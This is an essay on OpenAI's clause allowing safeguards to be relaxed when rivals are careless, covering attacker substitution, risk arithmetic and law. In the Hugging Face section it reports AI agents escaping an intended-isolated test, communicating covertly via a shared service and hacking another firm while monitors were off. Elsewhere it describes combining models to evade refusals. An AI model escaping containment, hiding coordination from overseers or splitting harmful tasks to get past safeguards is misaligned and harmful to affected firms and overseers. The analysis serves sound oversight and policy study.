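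Even a published copy of a safeguard may differ from what the company is running. xAI publishes the system prompts for its consumer products so that the public can see Grok's instructions. In July 2025, shortly before Grok 4's release, an earlier version of Grok praised Hitler and made antisemitic remarks. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI models, noted that a post-mortem from Grok's account attributed the remarks to instructions that were missing from the published prompts. Such a discrepancy matters more for Grok 4, because xAI relied on the system prompt for much of the model's resistance to misuse.

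Independent graders have the same difficulty. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades for safety, while Anthropic came first with a C+, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). A failing grade is a reason to look harder at a company, but it is an overall mark, and OpenAI would need to know about particular safeguards on a particular model.

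### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face shows how late outsiders learn about protections inside a company. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models, including an unreleased research model, in an environment it intended to be isolated. The models, working as many separate agents, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for solutions to their test problems.

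OpenAI had automated monitors that could have caught them. These monitors read a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces as it works, and flag dangerous plans. But OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that they "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

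| Date in 2026 | Inside OpenAI | What the public knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training reach the internet, and an internal team sees some of this activity | Nothing |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, but staff let the evaluation continue | Nothing |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 16 July | OpenAI has not yet connected its agents to the breach | Hugging Face discloses an attack by AI agents |
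| 21 July | OpenAI is investigating | OpenAI's models were responsible |
| 18 August | OpenAI requires wider monitoring | The earlier monitoring did not cover all training and other runs in which models used tools |
| 26 August | OpenAI has finished its technical report | The monitors had not run on these evaluations, and OpenAI had missed warning signs |

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, it knew that AI agents had carried it out but not which model powered them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. If Hugging Face could not identify the model even with the attackers' traces on its own servers, a competitor could not have known which monitors were switched off. The June alert became public only when OpenAI released its report two months later, according to Axios' *OpenAI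 saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

That summer, a competitor could not have learned from OpenAI's published policies that the monitors did not cover these evaluations. OpenAI released its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May, two days after agents first reached the internet through a flaw in its research systems.

Testing OpenAI's products would have been misleading, because a customer would have met a much better-behaved system than the one running inside the company. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could use, also took part in the breach, but OpenAI had removed the protections that customers encounter to measure the models' full ability. These included filters against dangerous cyber requests, the standing instructions in its coding product and a second model that reviews risky actions. In later experiments, OpenAI found that its normal product setup could make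 a model more than 100 times less likely to attack outside systems during the same kind of test.

In that case, the outsider's error would have been to overrate OpenAI's safeguards, which is the safer error for a competitor with a clause of its own. After the disclosures, a competitor could have made the opposite error by citing the missing monitors as proof that OpenAI lacked comparable safeguards. But when OpenAI disclosed the gap on 18 August, 38 days after the agents first broke into Hugging Face, it already required monitoring for training and evaluation runs in which its most capable models used tools. The competitor would have relaxed its own safeguards in response to a gap that OpenAI had at least partly closed.

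The disclosures also left unclear how much of its training OpenAI monitored in June, so an outsider would still have to ask the company. On 18 August OpenAI wrote that its earlier monitoring had focused on internal use of its best models and on their main training runs. Eight days later, its technical report on the incident described a focus on internal coding "rather than research workloads", which include training. The two accounts may be compatible, since OpenAI also wrote that it had monitored many training runs but not all of them.

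Asking OpenAI might not have been enough either. The staff who handled the June alert linked it to agents using a shared software service as a message board and as a route into the network, and they advised against stopping the test. When the service failed a week later, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating. If a competitor had asked those leaders in early July whether OpenAI's models were safely contained, they could have given a wrong answer in good faith.

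## Judging whether relaxing safeguards would raise overall risk

Even if OpenAI has confirmed that a rival's model is dangerous and poorly protected, it must still assess that relaxing its own safeguards "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". For misuse, the effect on risk depends mostly on what attackers would do after OpenAI's safeguards blocked them, which neither company can observe directly.

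### Whether attackers would switch

Williams and colleagues set out three conditions under which a company could lower its misuse protections to a rival's level without adding to the total risk. Attackers must know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together. Williams and colleagues assume that the models are equally capable and don't claim that the list is complete. They call the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold.

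Researchers who follow AI closely may know which models have weak safeguards, but an attacker may not, especially if nobody has published evidence of the rival model's dangerous abilities. The attacker might use the best-known product even if a lesser-known one would help more. This matters a great deal for OpenAI, whose products are among the best known, because weakening its safeguards would help attackers who had never heard of the rival's model.

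In most cases, attackers can probably switch to another model easily. Moving from a hosted model to one with downloadable weights is harder, because the attacker needs suitable hardware and the skill to set the model up. Some attackers will also have already built their tools around OpenAI's model, which makes switching harder for them.

OpenAI sees the requests it blocks but not what the senders do next. It could look for indirect evidence in the number of harmful requests it detects. If a rival's release had drawn attackers away, that number should fall in the following months. If it stayed steady, that would suggest many attackers did not know about the rival's model or did not want to use it. A fall would be harder to interpret, because attackers might only have learned to disguise their requests better.

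### What attackers gain from combining models

Williams and colleagues base their doubts about the third condition on *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024). Many harmful tasks have a difficult part that looks innocent and an easy part that is plainly malicious. A capable model that refuses harmful requests will still do the difficult part, and a weaker model that rarely refuses can do the rest. An attacker can therefore misuse the pair without jailbreaking either model.

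In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues tried to produce working code with a deliberate security flaw. They used 100 programming problems with three possible flaws each, for 300 tasks in total. One of three Claude 3 models wrote the code without any mention of the flaw, and one of five open-weight models then added it. For comparison, they had each model do the whole task alone, once as a single request and once in two steps. The two-step version showed whether any gain came from combining models or from splitting up the task.

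Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded on 43 per cent of the tasks. Opus alone never succeeded, and Llama alone succeeded on about 3 per cent at best. The Claude models nearly always refused, while the open-weight models usually answered but often lacked the skill. The gain from combining models varied with the open-weight model used. Adding Opus raised Mistral 7B's success rate from 24 to 50 per cent, but Mixtral 8x7B's only from 25 to 31 per cent.

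Jones and colleagues found the same pattern in other tasks. The best pair of models wrote working hacking scripts 22 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for the best single model. In a test with explicit images of people in unrealistic settings, a pair of image models succeeded 30 per cent of the time, while neither model exceeded 2 per cent alone.

The researchers had GPT-4 judge the code instead of security professionals, and an AI model wrote the programming problems. They argue that a jump from 3 to 43 per cent is too large for these shortcuts to explain. They seem right that the effect exists, but the exact percentages are a poor guide to today's far more capable models.

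Later work supports the general finding. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) reports that combining models on biology questions generally helped less, though still significantly, when the open-weight model was close to the frontier. The gain was larger for open-weight models that often refused, and one pair showed no gain. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that harmless-looking answers from a protected model could close about 40 per cent of the gap between an open-weight model and an unrestricted frontier model on dangerous chemistry tasks. Openly harmful answers helped more, so the safeguards reduced the benefit to an attacker without removing it.

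None of these experiments tested exactly the case Williams and colleagues describe, in which two equally capable models are both poorly protected. In the main experiment by Jones and colleagues, the stronger model kept its refusals throughout. A developer could use their result to argue for relaxing safeguards, because a well-protected model's refusals achieve less than they seem to if attackers can already get the difficult parts of a task from it. But even the best pair of models failed on half of the coding tasks, and the attacker had to find an innocent version of the difficult part, whereas with weaker safeguards he could ask for what he wanted directly.

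Jones and colleagues recommend that developers keep reassessing a model after its release, because every new model from any developer creates new combinations of models. By that reasoning, a rival's careless release could be a reason for OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards.

### A worked example

The number of attackers who succeed depends heavily on how many switch to a rival's model after being blocked. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 attackers try to use OpenAI's model to cause harm, and OpenAI blocks 95 of them. A rival's equally capable model lets through 60 per cent of the blocked attackers who try it. If all 95 switch, 57 succeed there, and adding the 5 whom OpenAI failed to block brings the total to 62. If only 30 per cent switch, the total is about 22.

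OpenAI now relaxes its safeguards so that they block 50 per cent of attempts. They are still stricter than the rival's, which block 40 per cent.

| What the blocked attackers do | Successes when OpenAI blocks 95% | Successes when OpenAI blocks 50% | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All try the rival, which lets 60% through | 62 | 80 | 18 |
| 30% try the rival, which lets 60% through | 22 | 59 | 37 |
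| All try a rival that blocks nothing | 100 | 100 | 0 |

More attackers succeed in the first two cases even though OpenAI remains more careful than its rival, so being more protective does not satisfy the condition on overall risk. If every blocked attacker switches to the other model, an attacker fails only when both models block him. That happens to 38 of the 100 attackers before the change (0.95 × 0.40) and 20 afterwards (0.50 × 0.40).

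More generally, let *b* be the share of attempts that OpenAI blocks, *s* the share of blocked attackers who switch, and *r* the share of those whom the rival lets through. The number of successes is then

100 × [(1 − *b*) + *b* × *s* × *r*].

Each percentage point of blocking that OpenAI gives up adds 1 − (*s* × *r*) successes. In the first row of the table, *s* × *r* is 0.6, so each point adds 0.4 and the 45 points add 18. The increase disappears only when *s* × *r* equals 1, which requires every blocked attacker to switch and succeed.

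The formula probably underestimates how much relaxing safeguards would raise overall risk. It leaves out any benefit attackers would get from combining the two models. It also applies the rival's overall 60 per cent failure rate to the attackers OpenAI has blocked. Those attackers are probably less skilled than average, so the rival's safeguards would stop more than 40 per cent of them.

OpenAI might also misjudge its own relaxed safeguards, since Williams and colleagues warn that companies may overrate their safety measures. If they blocked only 30 per cent of attempts instead of the intended 50 per cent, the total in the first row would rise to 88.

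### Accidents, loss of control and theft

The substitution argument depends on an attacker who chooses between models, so it does not apply to accidents. In an accident, a model harms people by behaving in a way its developer did not intend, for example by giving bad health advice or assisting a suicide attempt. Suppose two companies each have 10 million users, and a poorly protected model seriously harms one user in a million. If one company is careless, 10 people are seriously harmed, and the total rises to 20 if the other company relaxes its safeguards to match.

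The total could fall only if the relaxed model attracted users away from a rival's even more dangerous model. To show this, a company would need evidence that its new users had come from the rival and were not new to AI. Most accidents of this kind would not meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, so OpenAI could ignore them when applying its clause. They matter more for a company whose framework covers smaller harms, or whose misuse protections also protect ordinary users.

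Loss of control, in which a developer can no longer direct a model or shut it down, fits the argument even less well. If two companies each run an independent 1 per cent risk of it, the chance that at least one loses control is about 2 per cent (1 − 0.99² = 0.0199). The risks may not be independent, because companies that train models in similar ways could make the same mistake. That would lower the chance of at least one failure but raise the chance of both failing. Williams and colleagues suggest that several escaped models might make each other's behaviour worse, or exchange code and become harder to control.

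OpenAI's own precautions are just as useful when a rival is negligent. In November 2026 OpenAI wrote that it relies heavily on isolating its models during research because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". It tests that isolation by having its strongest models try to break out. An honest assessment of overall risk should therefore rule out nearly every proposal to weaken safeguards against misalignment, even though section 4.3 does not exempt those safeguards from adjustment.

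Thieves, like people who misuse models, can choose the easiest target. But each company with weak security gives thieves another place to steal from, even if it remains more secure than its rival. Suppose the rival has a 30 per cent chance of having its weights stolen this year. If OpenAI lets its own, independent chance rise from 5 to 20 per cent, the chance of at least one theft rises from about 34 to 44 per cent.

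A company may also store its next model on the same systems as its current one. Relaxing safeguards on those systems may look harmless if many other models are as capable as the current one, but it could expose a later model that no competitor has matched.

### What "meaningfully" could mean

OpenAI does not quantify "meaningfully" in section 4.3, or the "meaningful increase in risk of severe harm" that it uses to set capability thresholds. Anthropic's former clause relied on the increase being "small", which is no more precise.

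The choice of measure can matter as much as the size of the limit. Suppose that each success in the worked example carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack that kills 5,000 people. If every blocked attacker switches, relaxing safeguards raises the number of successes from 62 to 80 and the chance of at least one attack from 6.0 to 7.7 per cent. OpenAI could describe this as an increase of less than two percentage points, as a company that wanted to relax its safeguards presumably would. It could equally say that the expected number of attacks had risen by 29 per cent, or that the change would cause 90 more deaths on average.

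A limit expressed as a percentage of existing risk would perversely let OpenAI add more risk when its rivals had made the world more dangerous. If OpenAI treated any increase above 5 per cent as meaningful, it could allow about 3 more successes when the total was 62, but only 1 more when it was 22. A limit on expected deaths or on the added probability of an attack would avoid this.

Even the 5 per cent limit would leave OpenAI little room to relax its safeguards. If all blocked attackers switched to a rival that let 60 per cent of them through, OpenAI could reduce its blocking rate only from 95 to about 87 per cent. If 30 per cent switched, it could reduce the rate only to about 94 per cent. To reduce the rate to 50 per cent and stay within the limit, OpenAI would have to know that at least 90 per cent of the attackers it had blocked would succeed with the rival's model.

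One objection is that numbers like these give a false impression of precision. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its report *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* explains that nuclear engineers can often calculate risk from historical failure rates of components. AI developers have no such record. Their estimates are mostly qualitative, and any numbers often come from asking experts.

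This is a good reason to distrust any single estimate, but a company can decide how much added risk to accept even if it can't measure that risk well. OpenAI writes in its Frontier Governance Framework that it already estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It could therefore set a limit in the same terms before any rival gave it a reason to use the clause. If it set the limit afterwards, it would be hard to tell whether the limit had been chosen to justify the decision.

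Uncertainty should then count against relaxing safeguards. If OpenAI knew only that 30 to 100 per cent of blocked attackers would switch, the change in the worked example could add 18 to 37 successes, and OpenAI should compare the higher figure with its limit.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a rating of companies' policies, faults Microsoft for not using risk modelling to show that its thresholds and safeguards keep risk acceptable, and for making its assessment depend on other companies' tolerance for risk. OpenAI could answer much of the same criticism of section 4.3 by setting a limit in advance on how much risk may increase. It would still have to decide whether to measure that increase from a fixed or a moving baseline, which the Frontier Model Forum calls an open question.

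### A downloadable model of equal capability

The case for relaxing safeguards is strongest when another developer has published the weights of an equally capable model. Attackers can remove or avoid that model's safeguards, so nearly everyone who switches to it will succeed. Suppose 90 per cent of the attackers OpenAI blocks would switch, and all of them would succeed. About 90 attackers would then succeed under OpenAI's full safeguards and 95 under its relaxed ones, so OpenAI would be maintaining expensive protections for a small benefit. Attackers might also gain little from combining the two models, since the gains in the biology tests were smaller with capable open-weight models.

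Relaxing safeguards could also have benefits. Jones and colleagues point out that a model that explains technical material well might help attackers but could also help developers fix bugs. If OpenAI's filters were blocking security staff while attackers used the free model, relaxing those filters might lower the overall risk of a severe cyberattack.

The argument is weaker for a rival that hosts its own model, because that rival could still add safeguards. Suppose two companies host equally capable models without safeguards, and 100 attackers each try the second model if the first blocks them. All 100 succeed. If one company starts blocking 95 per cent of attempts, the blocked attackers switch to the other company's model and all 100 still succeed. If both companies block 95 per cent, only about 10 succeed. Each company could truthfully claim that its own safeguards would make no difference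 while the other has none, even though safeguards at both would stop about 90 attackers.

Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who breathes in asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each owner could say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some places would hold every owner liable. Williams and colleagues think AI companies could face similar claims, particularly if a company had recognised a risk and then weakened its protections because of a competitor. Once a model's weights are public, by contrast, nobody can add protections to the copies people already have, so a joint effort by the companies would achieve much less.

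A free model would still not justify relaxing every safeguard. Some attackers would keep using OpenAI's service because they lacked the hardware or skill to run the free model, and OpenAI's monitoring might catch them. The free model also would not justify weakening security on systems that held more advanced models, or safeguards against loss of control.

The argument also requires the models to be equally capable, and in July 2026 the best open-weight models were still months behind the closed ones in AISI's cybersecurity tests. By the time an open-weight model catches up with one of OpenAI's models, OpenAI will often have a better one. The argument could then support looser misuse protections on the older OpenAI model, but attackers would still have good reason to seek out the newer one.

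## Staying more protective than the rival and accounting for it publicly

After judging the effect on overall risk, OpenAI must still keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, share information that supports this claim, and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. The first requirement is the hardest to meet because OpenAI would have to keep comparing safeguards for as long as its own stayed relaxed, and the rival has no duty to tell it about changes.

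### Ranking two sets of safeguards

Ranking two companies' safeguards is easy when one company's are at least as strong in every respect, but often each company will be stronger somewhere. In an invented example, OpenAI's refusals and filters stop 90 per cent of attackers, and its account monitoring catches 40 per cent of those who get through, so 94 per cent fail in total. The rival's refusals and filters stop only 60 per cent, but its monitoring catches 80 per cent of the rest, so 92 per cent fail and OpenAI is slightly more protective. If the rival's monitoring really catches 90 per cent, its total rises to 96 per cent and the rival is more protective. A tester would see the large gap in refusals and filters but not the share of attackers that monitoring catches, which decides the ranking here.

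The security of model weights doesn't fit into such a total. OpenAI might be better than the rival at stopping misuse and worse at stopping theft, and its clause has no rule for weighing one against the other. A company that chooses its own weighting can usually find one that puts it ahead. A stricter rule would require OpenAI to match the rival on every kind of safeguard and beat it on at least one. That would make it harder for OpenAI to choose a convenient answer, but OpenAI would need to know about all of the rival's hidden protections to apply the rule.

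A company can also have stronger safeguards than a rival and still cause more harm, if its model is more capable. Suppose OpenAI blocks 60 of 100 attackers and the rival blocks 50. If each attacker who gets through has a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster with OpenAI's model and a 1 per cent chance with the rival's, the expected number of disasters is 0.8 for OpenAI and 0.5 for the rival. Comparing the risk that remains after safeguards would make more sense, but the condition refers only to the level of the safeguards.

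The condition is easiest to meet when the rival has published its model's weights, because almost any filter at OpenAI would then be "more protective". The case for relaxing misuse protections is also strongest then, so the condition on overall risk is the only real limit on doing so.

### Publishing the evidence

OpenAI could help attackers by publishing its evidence. A detailed account of its filters would show them what to get around, and naming a dangerous, poorly protected model would show them which one to use. In the earlier example of attackers switching models, relaxing OpenAI's safeguards added fewer successful attacks when more of the blocked attackers switched to the rival. A notice that sent attackers to the rival would therefore increase the overall danger while making OpenAI's adjustment look less harmful.

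A company can avoid some of this harm by publishing results and keeping its methods private. For security, the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* suggests that a company could report that competent testers had tried a particular kind of attack and failed. To support a ranking of its safeguards against a rival's, OpenAI could have one outside team spend the same number of hours attacking each company's products, then publish both success rates. This comparison would work only for safeguards that a customer can trigger, and the team would need the rival's permission to attempt jailbreaks.

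The rival could also dispute the claim. It might reply that OpenAI had tested an old version, as xAI could have done within days of Grok 4's launch, or that customers couldn't see the rival's main protections. A careless rival would have the same reason to say this as a careful one. OpenAI would then have to publish more sensitive evidence or leave the public to decide which company to believe. OpenAI could easily catch some mistakes by showing the rival its findings first.

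Past conduct gives outsiders some reason to doubt that voluntary disclosures will be complete. Goldman and Kahn reported that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report in April 2025 because, it said, the model was not a frontier model. According to the forum commentary, OpenAI's 2023 framework also promised independent audits of its evaluations, and OpenAI ignored that promise. Outsiders could more easily hold OpenAI to a notice if the company had committed beforehand to what the notice would contain.

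### What an adequate notice would contain

For an outsider to be able to check an adjustment, the notice would need to give:

- the rival's model, the version OpenAI examined and the dates of its tests
- the capability threshold OpenAI thinks the model has crossed, with the evidence
- the safeguards OpenAI thinks are missing, how it looked for them, and the rival's reply
- the OpenAI requirement that is changing, its old and new levels, and the models affected
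- the estimated change in overall risk, and the limit OpenAI had set in advance
- a comparison of the two companies' safeguards after the change, kind by kind, including any on which the rival is ahead
- who approved the change, and whether the SAG or any outside reviewer disagreed
- the date of the next review, and what would restore the old requirement
- what OpenAI has withheld, why, and who outside the company has seen it

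Without the old and new levels, nobody could add up a series of adjustments. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the part of Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) that deals with frameworks, offers a model for handling withheld material. A developer that redacts a document required by the law must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow, and must keep the full version for five years. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company redact or summarise its disclosures without requiring it to describe what it removed or keep the full version.

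If OpenAI published the notice a few weeks before acting, the rival could add the missing protections and remove the reason for the adjustment. A notice published afterwards could only explain a decision OpenAI had already carried out.

### The race-to-the-bottom objection

Williams and colleagues argue that a company that measures its risk against competitors lets the least responsible developer set the standard for the whole industry. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told Fortune in response to the 2025 framework that "the race to the bottom is speeding up", though his complaint was mainly about the race to build AI that surpasses humans. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said the sentence about adjusting requirements foreshadowed a race to the bottom, and that "what really governs their decisions is competitive pressure—not safety".

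The forum commentary is more favorable to the clause. Its author thinks a public admission with supporting information is better than the alternative, and that the clause might make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards are inadequate. But the author does not trust OpenAI to stay more protective than its rival, and doubts the SAG or the board could stop the leadership from doing what it wanted.

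OpenAI's clause requires it to stay more protective than its rival "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". This condition would stop such a race between two developers if both had the same clause and each knew exactly how well the other was protected. If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards to just above its rival's level, the rival could not then cite OpenAI as a reason to relax its own, because OpenAI would still be better protected. The decline would end after one step, although that step might take OpenAI almost all the way down to the rival's level.

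### How small errors add up

The reply is weaker if developers misjudge each other. Suppose two developers start with equal protection, scored at 100 for simplicity. Each underestimates the other's protection by 10 per cent and sets its own 5 per cent above that estimate.

The first developer estimates its rival's protection at 90 and lowers its own to 94.5 (90 × 1.05). It is now behind its rival but believes it is still ahead. The second developer then estimates the first's protection at about 85, when it is really 94.5, and lowers its own to 89.3. Each adjustment sets one developer's protection at 94.5 per cent of the other's actual level (0.9 × 1.05 = 0.945).

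| Adjustments so far | Level set by the latest developer to adjust |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 94.5 |
| 2 | 89.3 |
| 5 | 75.4 |
| 10 | 56.8 |

After ten adjustments, five by each developer, about 57 per cent of the original protection remains (0.945¹⁰ ≈ 0.568). Both developers believe they complied with the more-protective condition every time.

A large enough margin would prevent this. If a developer might underestimate its rival by a fraction *e*, it has to add a margin of at least *e* ÷ (1 − *e*) to its estimate. That is about 11 per cent for an error of 10 per cent, and about 43 per cent for an error of 30 per cent. OpenAI sets no margin, so any positive difference would satisfy its wording.

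The example assumes that the developers always underestimate each other's safeguards. If they overestimated them just as often, and raised their own whenever they seemed to have fallen behind, their levels would tend to recover. But there are reasons to expect underestimates. Outsiders are more likely to miss hidden safeguards than to imagine ones that don't exist. A company that has just saved money by relaxing its safeguards also has little incentive to look for evidence that it should restore them.

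The condition on overall risk should limit these adjustments, but a company could judge each small one harmless on its own and miss their combined effect. Williams and colleagues raise this concern and report that the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, has warned of it as "risk creep". To prevent it, a company would have to measure each new adjustment against its original safeguards and apply one limit to the total.

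OpenAI's trigger compares a rival's safeguards with "the ones we have committed to", but OpenAI doesn't specify whether this means its current or original requirements. If it means the current ones, the standard for judging rivals falls each time OpenAI lowers its requirements. If it means the original ones, a rival that has only lowered its safeguards to match OpenAI's could still count as careless and justify another reduction.

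### A single careless developer

Safeguards could also collapse suddenly even if nobody makes an error. Suppose five developers all have a protection score of 100, and one drops to 40. The other four measure this correctly and lower theirs to 42, 5 per cent above the rival's score. All four satisfy the more-protective condition, even though they have given up more than half of their protection in one round. If the first developer had dropped to zero, the condition would only require the others to keep some protection.

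Better information about rivals would slow the gradual decline but wouldn't prevent the rapid one. To prevent that, the four developers would have to keep their safeguards in place, either because relaxing them would raise overall risk or because someone had forced the careless developer to improve. Williams and colleagues think a rapid decline is possible unless a government can intervene. It would at least be visible, and they expect it to bring a public backlash sooner than a gradual decline would.

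The two kinds of decline could also combine. After the sudden fall to 42, the four developers might begin to misjudge one another and drift lower, even if the company that started the fall had repaired its model.

### Whether any developer has used a clause

No developer appears to have publicly invoked a competitor-adjustment clause by early December 2026. This is hard to confirm, because a single sentence in a long system card could satisfy OpenAI's wording. Rivals may also have influenced decisions without any public notice, since Google doesn't promise one and OpenAI's SAG can take baseline risk into account without one. If Anthropic had used its former clause, there would probably be a public record, because the company promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI in that case.

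OpenAI's best-known safety decisions of 2026 made its safeguards stricter, often at the cost of delay:

- In July it suspended internal access to a model trained for long-running tasks. Limited use had revealed new kinds of failure that its tests before deployment had missed, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).
- In August it announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning, or training by trial and feedback, that prepares models for release. It also kept its largest planned run on hold, as Free Press Journal reported.
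- From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. An agent in training had reached an outside chatbot through a flaw in the system that translates internet names into addresses. Monitors noticed within 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the task about two and a half hours after staff began to investigate, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report.
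- In November it was still holding back GPT-6.1 Astra.

These decisions took extra computing power and could delay work. The Next Web put the extra computing power for OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said staff could not continue their work until training runs met the new requirements, however long that took, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

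This record counts against Marcus's claim that competitive pressure is what really governs OpenAI's decisions. OpenAI accepted delays even though it said it did not know whether its rivals had comparable standards. It could have argued that stopping alone would only help them.

But these decisions are weak evidence of how OpenAI would use section 4.3. The pauses followed failures by its own models or evidence of a dangerous new capability, and mostly concerned the isolation and monitoring of models inside the company. A rival's carelessness is a poor reason to relax those protections, so OpenAI did not pass up a good opportunity to use the clause. The two training pauses with known lengths also lasted only about two weeks each.

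OpenAI had commercial reasons for caution too. Williams and colleagues note that a reputation for safety can attract customers, partners and staff, and limit the damage after an incident. OpenAI's models had just broken into another firm's systems, so it had a reputation to repair. A better test would be whether OpenAI kept paying for misuse filters after a rival released an unprotected model that matched one of OpenAI's current products and began to take its customers.

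### SB 53 and changes to a framework

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to follow its published framework but does not prescribe how strong the safeguards must be, so a developer can lower its own standard. After making a "material modification", it has 30 days to publish the new framework and a justification, so the change can take effect before the public knows about it. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law does not define "material modification".

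A developer whose framework already has a competitor-adjustment clause might not have to publish anything when it uses the clause, because it could argue that it was following its framework rather than changing it. OpenAI could not make this argument directly, because the framework it designated for the California law has no such clause.

SB 53 also prohibits a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its own models or about how it manages that risk. This rule is not limited to the designated framework, so although section 4.3 is in a separate policy, OpenAI could break the law if it used that section to weaken a safeguard and kept describing the old safeguard to the public.

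The prohibition does not cover statements made in good faith that are reasonable in the circumstances. OpenAI could therefore wrongly claim to be more protective than a rival without breaking any rule, provided it had reasonable grounds for the claim. The prohibition also does not cover a developer's claims about a competitor's model, which outsiders would find the hardest part of the notice to check.

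Developers must publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Weakening a filter or closing fewer accounts may leave the model itself unchanged, so it might not trigger a new report. An adjustment to an existing product could therefore be less visible than one made at a launch.

SB 53 provides little support for the substitution argument. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm from information that is already public in a similar form, but only if the source is something other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model trained on broad data). A developer could therefore rely on this exclusion if a textbook contained similar information, but not if only a rival's chatbot provided it.

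California can penalise a developer for misleading statements or for failing to follow its own framework (California, 2025, section on enforcement). The state's attorney general enforces the penalty, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. That is modest for a company with billions in revenue, so the publicity of a case would probably matter more than the fine.

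### The European code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats comparisons with other models differently for security and for safety. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based largely on the code, exempts models from the security requirements if they are less capable than a model anyone can download, because a thief would gain little by stealing them. METR warns that its template may not match the code completely.

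This exemption is narrower than the companies' own clauses. A developer could use it only if a competitor had published the weights of a more capable model. Careless storage of the competitor's weights would not be enough, and neither would a downloadable model of equal capability. Google, by contrast, may lower its security when its model is not meaningfully different from public models with weaker protection.

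The code has a category for models that are "similarly safe or safer" compared with another model. In METR's template, a developer can skip some repeat assessments and outside evaluations for such a model. This exemption reduces the checking required when a model resembles a safe one, but it does not permit a developer to match a dangerous model's safeguards. The template still allows development or release only when the developer judges the risk acceptable.

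It is unsettled whether a rival's conduct can influence that judgement. A developer could argue that its model's risk is acceptable because the model adds little to what rivals already offer. A regulator could answer that the developer must first make its own risk acceptable, whatever other companies do.

### Liability for a known risk

Someone harmed through a model with relaxed safeguards might also sue the company. Williams and colleagues point out that the company's earlier safeguards would show that it had recognised the risk. It could therefore hardly claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

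The company might argue that its decision made no difference because the attacker could have used the rival's model. This argument might succeed where courts ask whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct, as they often do. But some legal systems drop that test when several parties contribute to the same harm, as in the asbestos example. Williams and colleagues present this as a real risk for companies but do not analyze the law in full.

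The threat of liability could discourage companies from relaxing safeguards, but also from being open about it when they do. A notice that named the risk, the weakened safeguard and the expected increase in harm would give a claimant much of the evidence needed for a lawsuit. A cautious lawyer might advise OpenAI to publish as little as the clause allows, or to treat the change as an ordinary judgement about baseline risk that needs no notice. That advice could leave OpenAI worse off if a court later obtained the internal records and found that the company had lowered its safeguards because of a rival without telling the public.
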